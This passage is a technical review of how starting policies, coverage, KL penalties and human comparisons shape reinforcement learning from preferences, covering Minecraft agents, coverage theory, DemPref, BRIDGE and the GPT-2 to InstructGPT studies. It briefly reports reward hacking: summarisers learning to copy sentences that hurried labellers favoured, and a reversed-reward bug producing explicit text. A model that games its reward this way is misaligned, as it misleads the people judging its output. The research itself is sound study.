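| The same, without a KL penalty | Stalled after 100,000 episodes, with only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

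The best agent also made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal and time limit made iron pickaxes in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15%, and made the diamond pickaxe in 12%. Each condition had only one training run, but that matters less when the gap between conditions is this wide.

Coverage can run out partway through a task. The agents in the second row could reach the furnace, but Baker and colleagues suspect they were too unlikely to smelt iron with it for reinforcement learning to find that step, even when they held all the materials. The last row shows a different failure. The early-game policy had some latent ability to perform later steps because it had imitated players who performed them. Without a KL penalty, the agent probably lost that ability while still learning to chop wood, before the later steps could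 earn any reward. Baker and colleagues made the penalty strong at first and weakened it steadily so that the agent could eventually move far from the imitated behaviour.

A starting policy's visible skill was a poor guide to its value, which depended more in the end on what the policy could do at low probability. Baker and colleagues made another version of the general policy by imitating contractors who were building a house. Before any reinforcement learning, this version produced 213 times as many crafting tables as the general policy and could make stone tools, while the early-game version produced only 2.5 times as many and showed no new skills. In preliminary runs, the house-building policy improved faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron.

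The experiment gave no reward for walking up to a tree or hitting it for two seconds, but a person comparing clips could have favoured both behaviours. Nobody tested whether such judgements could lead a random policy to its first log. The abstract's claim that these tasks are "impossible to learn from scratch" applies only to the full mouse-and-keyboard controls and the methods of 2022. Other researchers had already obtained diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes by simplifying the controls, which also makes success more likely.

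### What theory proves about coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs that the experiments mix together. One is the number of answers for which an algorithm requests feedback. The other is the computation, measured by the number of answers it must sample from the model. They define coverage through the coefficient

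$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting policy and $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy once the KL penalty is taken into account. A small coefficient means good coverage. It is roughly the number of samples one would have to draw from the starting policy before a good answer appeared by chance. In the ten-choice game with a very weak penalty, $C$ is about 35 for the policy trained on demonstrations and 3.6 trillion for random play.

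Their first theorem concerns computation. An algorithm that works on all problems of a given size must, on the hardest of them, either request feedback on at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C$, up to ceilings that depend on the KL penalty and the complexity of the problem. The first option is impractical when there are trillions of possible answers. The proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among many useless ones. An algorithm can keep sampling from the starting policy until it finds the good answer, or search through possible settings of the policy's parameters, which takes exponentially long.

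The KL penalty shortens the search from a random start, but only because the best policy under the penalty almost never succeeds. Suppose success in the ten-choice game is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The best policy can then raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. That is enough to take the policy that succeeds once in 35 attempts to 99.8% success. From a random start, the best policy would still succeed only about once in 160 million attempts.

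Poor coverage does not in principle require more feedback labels. An earlier method called XPO, which deliberately seeks out unfamiliar answers, needs an amount of feedback that does not depend on $C$. Online direct preference optimisation, which learns from answers sampled from the current policy, can need a number of labels that grows with $C$. The wasted feedback in the ten-choice game, where a person is shown trillions of identical failures, is therefore partly due to how the method chooses pairs. A better method could discard the repetitive pairs before anyone saw them, though it would still have to generate them.

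Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that does this. It draws many pairs of answers from the starting policy and describes each answer by a list of numerical features. It requests feedback on a pair only when the two answers differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. It fits a reward model to this feedback, then samples again from the starting policy and keeps each answer with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. The amount of feedback does not depend on $C$, but the computation grows roughly in proportion to $C$.

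They also prove a limit on methods that explore only by changing the training objective and then sampling from the resulting policy. If the randomised exponential time hypothesis (a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logical problems) is true, no such method can use both feedback and computation efficiently in every case. XPO is one of these methods, so even when it needs fewer labels, it can take impractically long to run.

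The coverage coefficient for whole answers can be large even when the coefficient for each step is small, because the coefficients multiply. In the ten-choice game, the trained policy's coefficient is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, at each step, but about 35 over all ten. A second algorithm explores step by step and returns to promising partial answers, so its computation depends on the coefficient for a single step. It also requires that simple, step-by-step rules can express the best policy.

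These proofs cover only a narrow class of policies and assume that the best policy belongs to it. Policies in this class reweight the starting policy's answers according to a weighted sum of fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. Foster and colleagues expect the lower limit on computation to be relevant more widely, but say that extending their algorithms to general networks is perhaps the most important open question. The main results also use numerical rewards. SpannerSampling works with pairwise preferences after a small change, but the upper bound on the feedback it needs is then larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

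Experiments with real language models fit the prediction about coverage, at least when only complete success is rewarded. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tried to train several versions of one model, which differed in how likely they already were to produce a target quotation, to produce it, with an automatic check as the reward. Those that initially gave the quotation almost no probability, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, learned nothing. Training also failed for chains of reasoning that the model was unlikely to generate in full. The paper treats these failures as support for the "coverage principle" of *The Coverage Principle* (2025), which holds that pretraining helps later training mainly by giving good answers a non-negligible probability.

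For developers choosing a model to fine-tune, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends measuring the range of answers a model can produce as well as its first attempt. A model that solves a problem once in 35 tries will usually fail on a single try, just like a model that never solves it, but only the first can produce a correct answer for a judge to prefer.

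## Human labels: what a starting policy saves

A starting policy can be worth having even on a task that a random policy could learn, if it reduces the number of questions people have to answer. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that demonstrations halved the human time needed in Atari, but their agents used the demonstrations in several ways at once, so the estimate does not show which use saved the time. Demonstrations can improve the policy, so that people compare better clips, and they can improve the initial guess at the reward, so that people have less to correct. Only the first benefit is an argument for a starting policy, because a policy with random weights could also learn from a better guess at the reward.

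### What an hour of comparisons can convey

A two-way choice can convey at most one bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin, and most comparisons convey less. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, measure the expected information in a question as

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward})\big]$$

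where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The left-hand entropy is the uncertainty about the answer before the person gives it. The right-hand entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the person's true reward function, because people make mistakes and sometimes find two clips equally good.

Suppose a person takes four seconds per comparison, a typical pace for Christiano's contractors, and so gives 900 answers in an hour. Suppose also that one answer in ten is wrong. If both answers seem equally likely beforehand, the left-hand entropy is 1 bit. The mistakes account for

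$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

bits, which leaves 0.53 bits per answer, or about 480 bits for the hour. This agrees with the few hundred bits per hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimated.

An hour of questions yields 480 bits only if every question is as informative as possible. If the reward model already predicts the person's answer with 80% confidence, the left-hand entropy falls to 0.72 bits and the answer conveys only 0.25 bits. An hour of such questions yields about 230 bits. If the two clips are identical, the person can only guess, and both entropies are 1 bit, so the answer conveys no information.

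Asking labellers for more than a two-way choice can yield more information per query. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) found that, in simulated driving and landing tasks, a full ranking of three options was as useful as a single choice among five. This is consistent with the information each can convey, since a ranking of three has six possible outcomes and conveys up to 2.6 bits, while a choice among five conveys up to 2.3. By the same reasoning, when OpenAI's labellers ranked nine answers for InstructGPT, each ranking conveyed at most 18.5 bits, although it expands into 36 pairwise comparisons.

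Whether 480 bits is a lot depends on what the person has to specify. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of four known quantities, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and each weight can take one of 20 values. There are then 160,000 possible reward functions, so identifying the right one takes about 17 bits, or about 33 answers at 0.53 bits each. A neural network can represent far more reward functions, which is one reason the reward models in earlier experiments needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

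A demonstration can convey much more information than a comparison because, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) notes, it shows the person's action at every time step. In an Atari game with 18 actions, each choice of action can convey up to 4.2 bits, so about 115 choices have the same maximum as the whole hour of comparisons. Demonstrations actually convey far less than their maximum, since a player's actions are mostly predictable from earlier ones, and some reflect habit or clumsiness. Even an informative demonstration can mislead about what a person wants. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

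### A rough guess from demonstrations, refined by comparisons

Demonstrations convey more and comparisons mislead less, so Palan and colleagues combined them in a method called DemPref. A person first steers the robot through the task, and the demonstrations give every possible reward function a probability:

$$b(w) \propto P(w)\,\exp\Big(\beta\, w \cdot \sum_i \Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights that defines a reward function, and $P(w)$ is the probability of those weights before any demonstration. $\Phi(\xi_i)$ lists the features of demonstration $i$, such as the gripper's average distance from its target, and $\beta$ sets how much to trust the demonstrator's skill. Reward functions that give the demonstrations high scores become more probable. The person then compares clips, and each answer updates the same probabilities through a Bradley-Terry-type formula.

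Suppose a robot arm must reach past a block, and only two reward functions are possible, both equally probable at first. Reward A favours keeping the arm low, and reward B favours staying well away from the block. If the person's demonstration scores 3 under A and 1 under B, and $\beta$ is 0.5, A becomes e^1, or about 2.7, times as probable as B, so its probability rises to 73%. The robot then offers a low path close to the block and a high path far from it. A person with reward A would choose the low path 90% of the time, and a person with reward B 20% of the time. If the person chooses the low path, the probability of A rises to 92%. Without the demonstration, it would be 82% after the same choice.

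Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on simulated highway driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. A program with a hand-tuned reward function simulated the person. It produced demonstrations by planning for high reward, and it answered questions with some noise. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, DemPref was as accurate as comparisons alone after 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. Each condition had only eight runs, and the figures of 30 and 35 exceed the 25 questions allowed in the described set-up.

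Using three demonstrations instead of one helped in the landing task and early in the driving task. In the reaching task it slowed learning, though learning was still faster than with no demonstrations. Palan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the poorer quality of the reaching demonstrations, which concentrated probability on the wrong reward functions. They recommend a single demonstration as the reliable choice.

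In the reaching task, the demonstration saved ten questions. Answering them would take 40 seconds at four seconds each, but the program also took about 45 seconds to generate each question on the physical robot. The demonstration therefore saved about eight minutes, less the time it takes to learn the controls and record it.

In the user study, 15 participants taught a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each participant used two systems. In one, they gave five demonstrations, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the reward function from them alone. In the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. Participants rated the robot trained with DemPref as better at the task and said they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it significantly easier to use, and several complained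 about the wait between questions. With demonstrations alone, the robot often did not reach for the target, because the inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the block.

The study is evidence that adding comparisons improves on demonstrations alone. But no participant used comparisons alone, so the evidence that demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed comes entirely from simulated people.

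Demonstrations can also improve the questions people are asked. In a variant of DemPref, the person ranks the demonstration against two new clips, and the favourite carries over into the next question, so that each question includes at least one reasonable clip. In the driving task, the standard method needed far more than 25 questions to match ten of these three-clip questions when the initial demonstration was poor, and about 20 when it was good. Some of this gain may come from ranking three clips instead of choosing between two.

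### Why demonstrations should come first

The order of the two kinds of data matters because a computer can use what it has already learned to choose its questions. An older method, volume removal, selects the questions whose answers are least predictable. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice meets this standard perfectly, since nobody can predict which copy the person will pick. Their example is asking someone whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The same problem may have affected the door-opening experiment of Nabail and colleagues, where the system chose the least predictable pairs.

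Choosing questions by information gain avoids the problem, because the formula subtracts the person's uncertainty. The best questions are those whose answers the computer cannot predict but the person can give easily. In tests with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 people with the real arm, participants rated these questions easier than those from volume removal. The formula also tells the computer when to stop, provided the burden of each question on the person's time is expressed in the same units as information. It should stop when even the best remaining question would impose a burden greater than the information it conveys.

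Bıyık and colleagues then prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information about the person's reward function as the reverse order. The total splits into two parts:

$$I(w;\,D,\,\text{answers}) = I(w;\,D) + I(w;\,\text{answers} \mid D)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The information from the demonstrations alone is the same in either order, because the person would have given the same demonstrations anyway. Questions chosen with the demonstrations in hand can target whatever is still unclear, whereas questions chosen beforehand may ask about things that the demonstrations would have settled.

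The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The person demonstrates behaviour with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, as in the formula for $b(w)$.
- The demonstrations do not depend on the questions. A person who watches the robot fail and then demonstrates the part it got wrong is outside the theorem.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- The person's answers depend only on their reward function and the question in front of them.

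The proof is also weaker for a series of questions than for a single question. DemPref picks each question for its immediate information gain, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach is not guaranteed to find the best series. Questions chosen without the demonstrations could therefore happen to form a better series.

In 100 simulated runs on each of four tasks, one demonstration followed by 15 questions was consistently but only slightly better than the reverse order. Leaving out the demonstration made learning much less accurate, especially in the first few questions. The demonstration in these runs was the best of 500,000 candidate behaviours, with no human error, so the results measure the benefit of an excellent demonstration.

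The more important limitation for the fine-tuning argument is that DemPref used demonstrations only to estimate the reward. After the comparisons, the researchers trained the robot's policy separately, by reinforcement learning on the finished reward function. The experiments therefore show that demonstrations can reduce the number of human labels needed, but they don't show that a starting policy can.

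### Searching only near a cloned expert

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the policy side directly. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, has three steps:

1. Use behavioural cloning to copy an expert from $n$ demonstrations, and use the same demonstrations to estimate how the environment responds to actions.
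2. Build a confidence set, which contains every policy whose behaviour is within a certain distance of the clone's. The distance is large enough that the set very probably includes the expert.
3. In each of $T$ rounds, pick two policies from the set, run both and ask which result is better. The answers gradually rule out policies until few or none remain besides the best.

The algorithm picks the pairs it is most uncertain about, as DemPref does, but stays within the confidence set. The clone becomes more accurate as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, so the set can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

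Macuglia and colleagues measure performance by regret. The regret in one round is the gap between the best policy's score and the average score of the two policies in the comparison. Their theorem bounds the total over all rounds:

$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

Because of the factor $\sqrt{T}$, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls as answers accumulate. The logarithm reflects how demonstrations affect the search for the right preferences. When $n$ is large compared with $T$, the remaining policies behave much like the expert, so comparing any two of them adds little regret.

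The quantity $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action that the expert ever produces at a given step. On average, $n\gamma_{\min}$ of the $n$ demonstrations include it. If an expert pilot makes a certain emergency manoeuvre on one flight in 1,000, 100 recorded flights will probably not contain it, and the bound will be weak. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

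If we ignore the hidden factors and assume 100 rounds with $\gamma_{\min}$ at 0.05, the bound is 15.5 + 14.1, or about 30, with 10 demonstrations and 3.1 + 1.4, or 4.5, with 1,000. A hundred times as many demonstrations lowers the bound by a factor of between six and seven. With unlimited demonstrations, the bound falls to zero.

That limit is less impressive than it sounds because the theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and defines regret relative to that demonstrator. With unlimited demonstrations from a perfect expert, the clone would also be perfect, and comparisons would be unnecessary. The theorem does not show how comparisons could take a policy beyond a flawed demonstrator. If the best policy behaves very differently from the demonstrator, more demonstrations would only exclude that policy with more confidence. The Breakout tester who never dug a tunnel behind the bricks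 was such a demonstrator.

The theorem also assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, which removes most of the difficulty of learning a reward from images or text. Regret also doesn't measure the number of labels used. BRIDGE requires a comparison in every round, however many demonstrations it has, so the theorem implies a saving in labels only if people stop answering once the behaviour is good enough.

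### Four tests of the confidence set

The formula for the size of the confidence set is too cautious to use as is. For StarMDP, a test environment with just five states and four actions, it gives a radius above 100 at 90% confidence with two demonstrations, though no two policies can be more than 1 apart. The set would need more than 100,000 demonstrations to exclude any policy. The experiments must therefore have used much smaller radii, without the theorem's guarantee. Macuglia and colleagues found that BRIDGE did little better than comparisons alone on a simulated arm when the radius was large, and that the set left out the best policies when the radius was too small.

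BRIDGE had lower total regret than two baselines in all four environments tested. One baseline used behavioural cloning alone, and the other learned from comparisons online without the confidence set. A program supplied all the preferences, based on the true reward.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Policies the comparison baseline could choose from |
|---|---|---|
| StarMDP, with five states | 2 | All 1,024 fixed policies |
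| Gridworld, a 4 × 4 grid | 10 | BRIDGE's candidates (fewer than 50), plus random policies to make 1,000 |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 20 | Apparently the clone and noisy copies of it |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 30 | Apparently the clone and noisy copies of it |

As the last column indicates, the baseline mostly did not learn from scratch. Only in StarMDP did it clearly search a set of policies produced without the demonstrations. In the other environments, the clone had helped produce the candidates, and in Reacher and Ant, the researchers left out most of the useless policies that a random start would include. BRIDGE's advantage there comes from searching a smaller neighbourhood of the clone than the baseline did. A policy with random weights might have needed many more labels than the baseline, but the experiments do not measure how many.

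Both methods picked the best candidate from a fixed list and did not adjust a policy's weights in response to feedback. In Reacher and Ant, each round also compared two policies ten times, so 200 rounds would require 2,000 answers from a person, which would take more than two hours at four seconds each.

In a further Gridworld experiment, Macuglia and colleagues tested how much the method depends on good demonstrations. They replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and measured the share of candidate policies that stayed in the confidence set. A smaller share is better because it leaves fewer policies to search.

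| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Collecting more clean demonstrations kept narrowing the search. When one action in ten was random, increasing the number of demonstrations from 80 to 1,000 barely narrowed it further. When one in five was random, the demonstrations hardly narrowed it at all.

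### When earlier data brings no statistical gain

Theoretical results do not always show a benefit from training on existing data first. Macuglia and colleagues cite a result from *Policy Finetuning* (Xie and colleagues, 2021) that pretraining on non-expert data does not reduce the amount of experience a learner needs if the learner receives the true reward during later training.

The two results are compatible because their settings differ in the quality of the data and the form of the feedback. BRIDGE starts with demonstrations from an optimal expert and then learns from comparisons. Xie and colleagues consider data from a policy that may be far from optimal, followed by numerical rewards. Expert data indicates where the best policy lies, so an algorithm can search only there. If it did the same with data from a mediocre policy, it could rule out the best behaviour. The Gridworld results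 with random actions fit this explanation, although they also used comparisons.

The contrast changes both the data and the feedback, so it does not show that demonstrations help more when learning from preferences than when learning from rewards. An expert's demonstrations might help just as much with rewards. Separating the two effects would require a theorem or experiment that varied the data and the feedback independently.

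Xie and colleagues' result is also consistent with the Minecraft experiment, in which agents had a known reward but learned almost nothing without imitation. Results about statistical efficiency usually concern the best possible algorithm on the hardest problems. The Minecraft agents used an ordinary algorithm that explored by trying random variations, and a starting policy can help such an algorithm greatly even when the best possible algorithm would not need one.

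### Saving labels through the reward model

If human labels are the bottleneck, another option is to start with an untrained policy and build prior knowledge into the reward model. This determines how much people have to teach the reward model through their labels, whereas prior knowledge in the policy determines which behaviours they compare.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022) take this second approach in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. They use meta-learning, which here means training the reward model on a range of earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few comparisons. This requires preference data from earlier tasks that resemble the new one, so the method spreads the labeling work across tasks and makes most sense for someone who plans to train many related skills.

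*Residual Reward Models* describes a way to use knowledge about a single task. The total reward is

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a)$$

where $r_0$ is a prior reward that stays fixed and $r'$ is a correction learned from comparisons. The prior can be a hand-written formula, code from a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations. Suppose a reward inferred from demonstrations gives 0.8 for hovering over a button and 0.6 for pressing it. If people prefer the press, the correction can learn −0.3 for hovering and +0.4 for pressing, which changes the totals to 0.5 and 1.0.

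On a task in which a simulated arm presses a button, adding a correction to the inferred reward reached a 100% success rate, whereas fine-tuning the inferred reward model on the comparisons stalled at 20%. According to the researchers, the network first learns to tell demonstrations from other behaviour, and abruptly switching to learning from comparisons damages what it learned, which keeping the inferred reward fixed prevents.

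This failure occurred in one task and is not inevitable. DemPref also moves from demonstrations to comparisons, but it uses both to update the same probabilities over a few weights, so there is no network to destabilise. The InstructGPT reward model also changed objective, from writing text to scoring it, and still worked. But it started with a general representation of language, whereas the button-pressing model started with a score that comparisons then had to overturn. A starting policy may be safe to fine-tune where a starting reward model is not, so evidence about one should not count as evidence about the other.

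The residual experiments also separate the effect of the reward from that of the policy better than most experiments do. The researchers left out PEBBLE's exploration stage, so the policy had no training before the comparisons began. A scripted teacher normally gave 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels over a full run. When the researchers cut this to 5 labels at a time, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. With a prior reward from a formula or a language model, it stayed at 85% or more. On these tasks, a good initial guess at the reward allowed a tenfold cut in labels without any starting policy.

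The separation is still imperfect, because a prior reward soon improves the policy too. An arm rewarded for approaching the button will produce more useful clips than one that moves aimlessly. But the prior was rarely enough on its own. In two tasks where the full method reached 100% success, policies trained only on prior rewards succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Demonstrations were the weakest of the three priors when labels were scarce. The researchers suggest that 50 demonstrations cover too few situations, so the inferred reward gives little guidance elsewhere. Demonstrations also gave the least protection against wrong labels. The following success rates on the button task come from runs in which the scripted teacher deliberately gave some wrong labels.

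| Prior reward | 10% wrong labels | 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written formula | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Code from a language model | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

Raising the error rate from 10% to 15% reduces the most information an answer can convey by about a quarter, from 0.53 bits to 0.39. The success rates in these results fell by much more, because real algorithms do not extract all the information in the answers. An estimate such as 480 bits an hour is therefore an upper limit, and an algorithm may need several times the calculated number of labels.

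In one test, five volunteers gave 400 preferences on a window-opening task. With a simple prior that rewarded the arm for approaching the window, the method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. But the interface displayed each clip's true reward above it as a "soft reference", so the volunteers' answers were not independent of that reward. The test shows that the method can work with a small number of human labels, but the volunteers had help that they wouldn't have on a task for which nobody has written a reward.

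## Language models: preference training that stays near the pretrained model

Pretraining gives a language model the coverage that game-playing agents got from demonstrations. Preference training then has to make the model's good answers more common without damaging the ability that produced them. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, because they expect staying close to preserve its abilities and limit reward hacking. The evidence for these two benefits differs, and a model can get one without the other.

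### How the penalty reweights answers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 model to maximise a score with two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The left-hand term is the average reward. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's answers, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The logarithm is about 2.3 for an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy does.

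If the policy could take any form, the best one would be

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the model has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
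|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gives a vague explanation | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Gives a clear explanation | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which turn the reference probabilities into 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, 1.69, gives the fourth column. This is the best balance because each answer's reward, minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, is 0.52. If this value were higher for one answer, the policy could improve its total score by giving that answer more often.

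The clear explanation has by far the highest reward, but its probability is only 12% at β = 1 because the reference policy rarely gives it. Halving β squares every multiplier and raises that probability to 59%. The average reward rises from 0.32 under the reference policy to 0.82 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.30 and then 2.21.

An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability, however high its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. Real language models give every string some probability, but it can be too small to matter. Suppose a fourth answer has a reward of 6 and a reference probability of one in a trillion. At β = 1, the best policy would give it only about once in four billion attempts. At β = 0.1, the formula would make it almost certain, but reinforcement learning can reward only the answers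 that the policy produces, and the policy would have to sample about a trillion answers to find this one.

A reference policy with random weights would be useless for this purpose. GPT-2 builds text from 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in two of the tasks it had to write 24 tokens. A policy that picks every token with equal probability gives each of the roughly 7 × 10^112 possible continuations the same probability. The formula would therefore rank fluent sentences and gibberish by reward alone, and the penalty would pull the policy towards random text. The reward model would have to supply all the knowledge of grammar and meaning, although it was trained only on people's comparisons of fairly fluent texts.

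Ziegler and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained GPT-2 to write positive text, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness in the output, which is mathematically the same as penalising distance from a uniformly random policy. The policy started from pretrained weights, but the published samples are strings of disconnected words such as "love", "ride" and "instantly". Training with neither the penalty nor the bonus also produced gibberish. In this experiment, the policy therefore needed a good reference to stay close to as well as a good starting point.

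### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Three OpenAI studies established the practice between 2019 and 2022. In all of them, people supplied the comparisons and judged the results.

| Study | Starting policy | Human labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | 5,000 choices among four texts for style; 60,000 for summaries | Labellers chose the trained model over the starting model 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text |
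| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style models after supervised fine-tuning on summaries | 64,832 comparisons | A 1.3-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries 61% of the time |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | Rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts | Labellers chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time |

In the style tasks, people judged only whether a text was positive or vividly descriptive. Ziegler's team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference policy partly defined the task. This may be why 5,000 labels were enough, and the model did no better with 20,000.

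Preference training worked less well for summaries, where the model mostly learned to copy. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 91% for news articles, but the trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and hurried labellers may have looked for copying because it was quick to spot.

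The same study compared preference training that started from pretrained GPT-2 with preference training that started from GPT-2 already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. After preference training, the model with the supervised start copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. The other model copied more, but labellers preferred it by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, they found that 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for the model with the supervised start. An automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries ranked the model with the supervised start higher. The starting policy clearly affected the results, but the supervised fine-tuning did not clearly improve them.

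A programming error also showed the limits of staying close to natural language. The error reversed the reward, so training favoured the text that labellers would rate lowest, while the penalty still kept the output fluent. Because the instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that kind of text.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concluded from the copying that labellers needed closer supervision. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers and monitored their work, and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat human-written Reddit summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate such summaries, did so 43% of the time. Longer summaries account for part of the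 gain. Correcting for length lowered the score of their 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model by about five points, to 65%.

This is good evidence that comparisons add something to imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but weaker evidence that they are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations to test against.

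InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost any request. A version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of the gain came from getting GPT-3 to follow instructions at all, which a well-chosen prompt can also do. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 alone and 71% when GPT-3 had such a prompt. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

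Developers could add preference training to an existing model with a small fraction of the computation used to pretrain it. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and the final reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining computation. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day.

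### The missing control

None of the main comparisons in these three studies includes a policy that started from random weights and learned from preferences, and every baseline had at least been pretrained. The results therefore show that preference training improves pretrained models, but they do not measure how much pretraining contributed.

Nobody would expect such a control to succeed, because a rough calculation suggests that these preference datasets contain far too little information to teach a network English. A choice among four texts conveys at most 2 bits, so the 60,000 labels for summaries conveyed at most 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The 64,832 comparisons in the later study conveyed at most 8 kilobytes. Even if every InstructGPT labeller had ranked nine answers to each prompt, the limit would have been about 76 kilobytes, which is 25 to 38 pages of ordinary text. That can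 be enough to teach a fluent model which of its answers people prefer.

The calculation counts only the information in the labels. A network could also learn from the texts that people compared, but that would be learning by imitation, as in pretraining.

### Why judging can improve on imitation

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, including poor ones. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Comparisons can add that distinction, because a labeller who compares two summaries can reject the invented fact and ignore the synonym.

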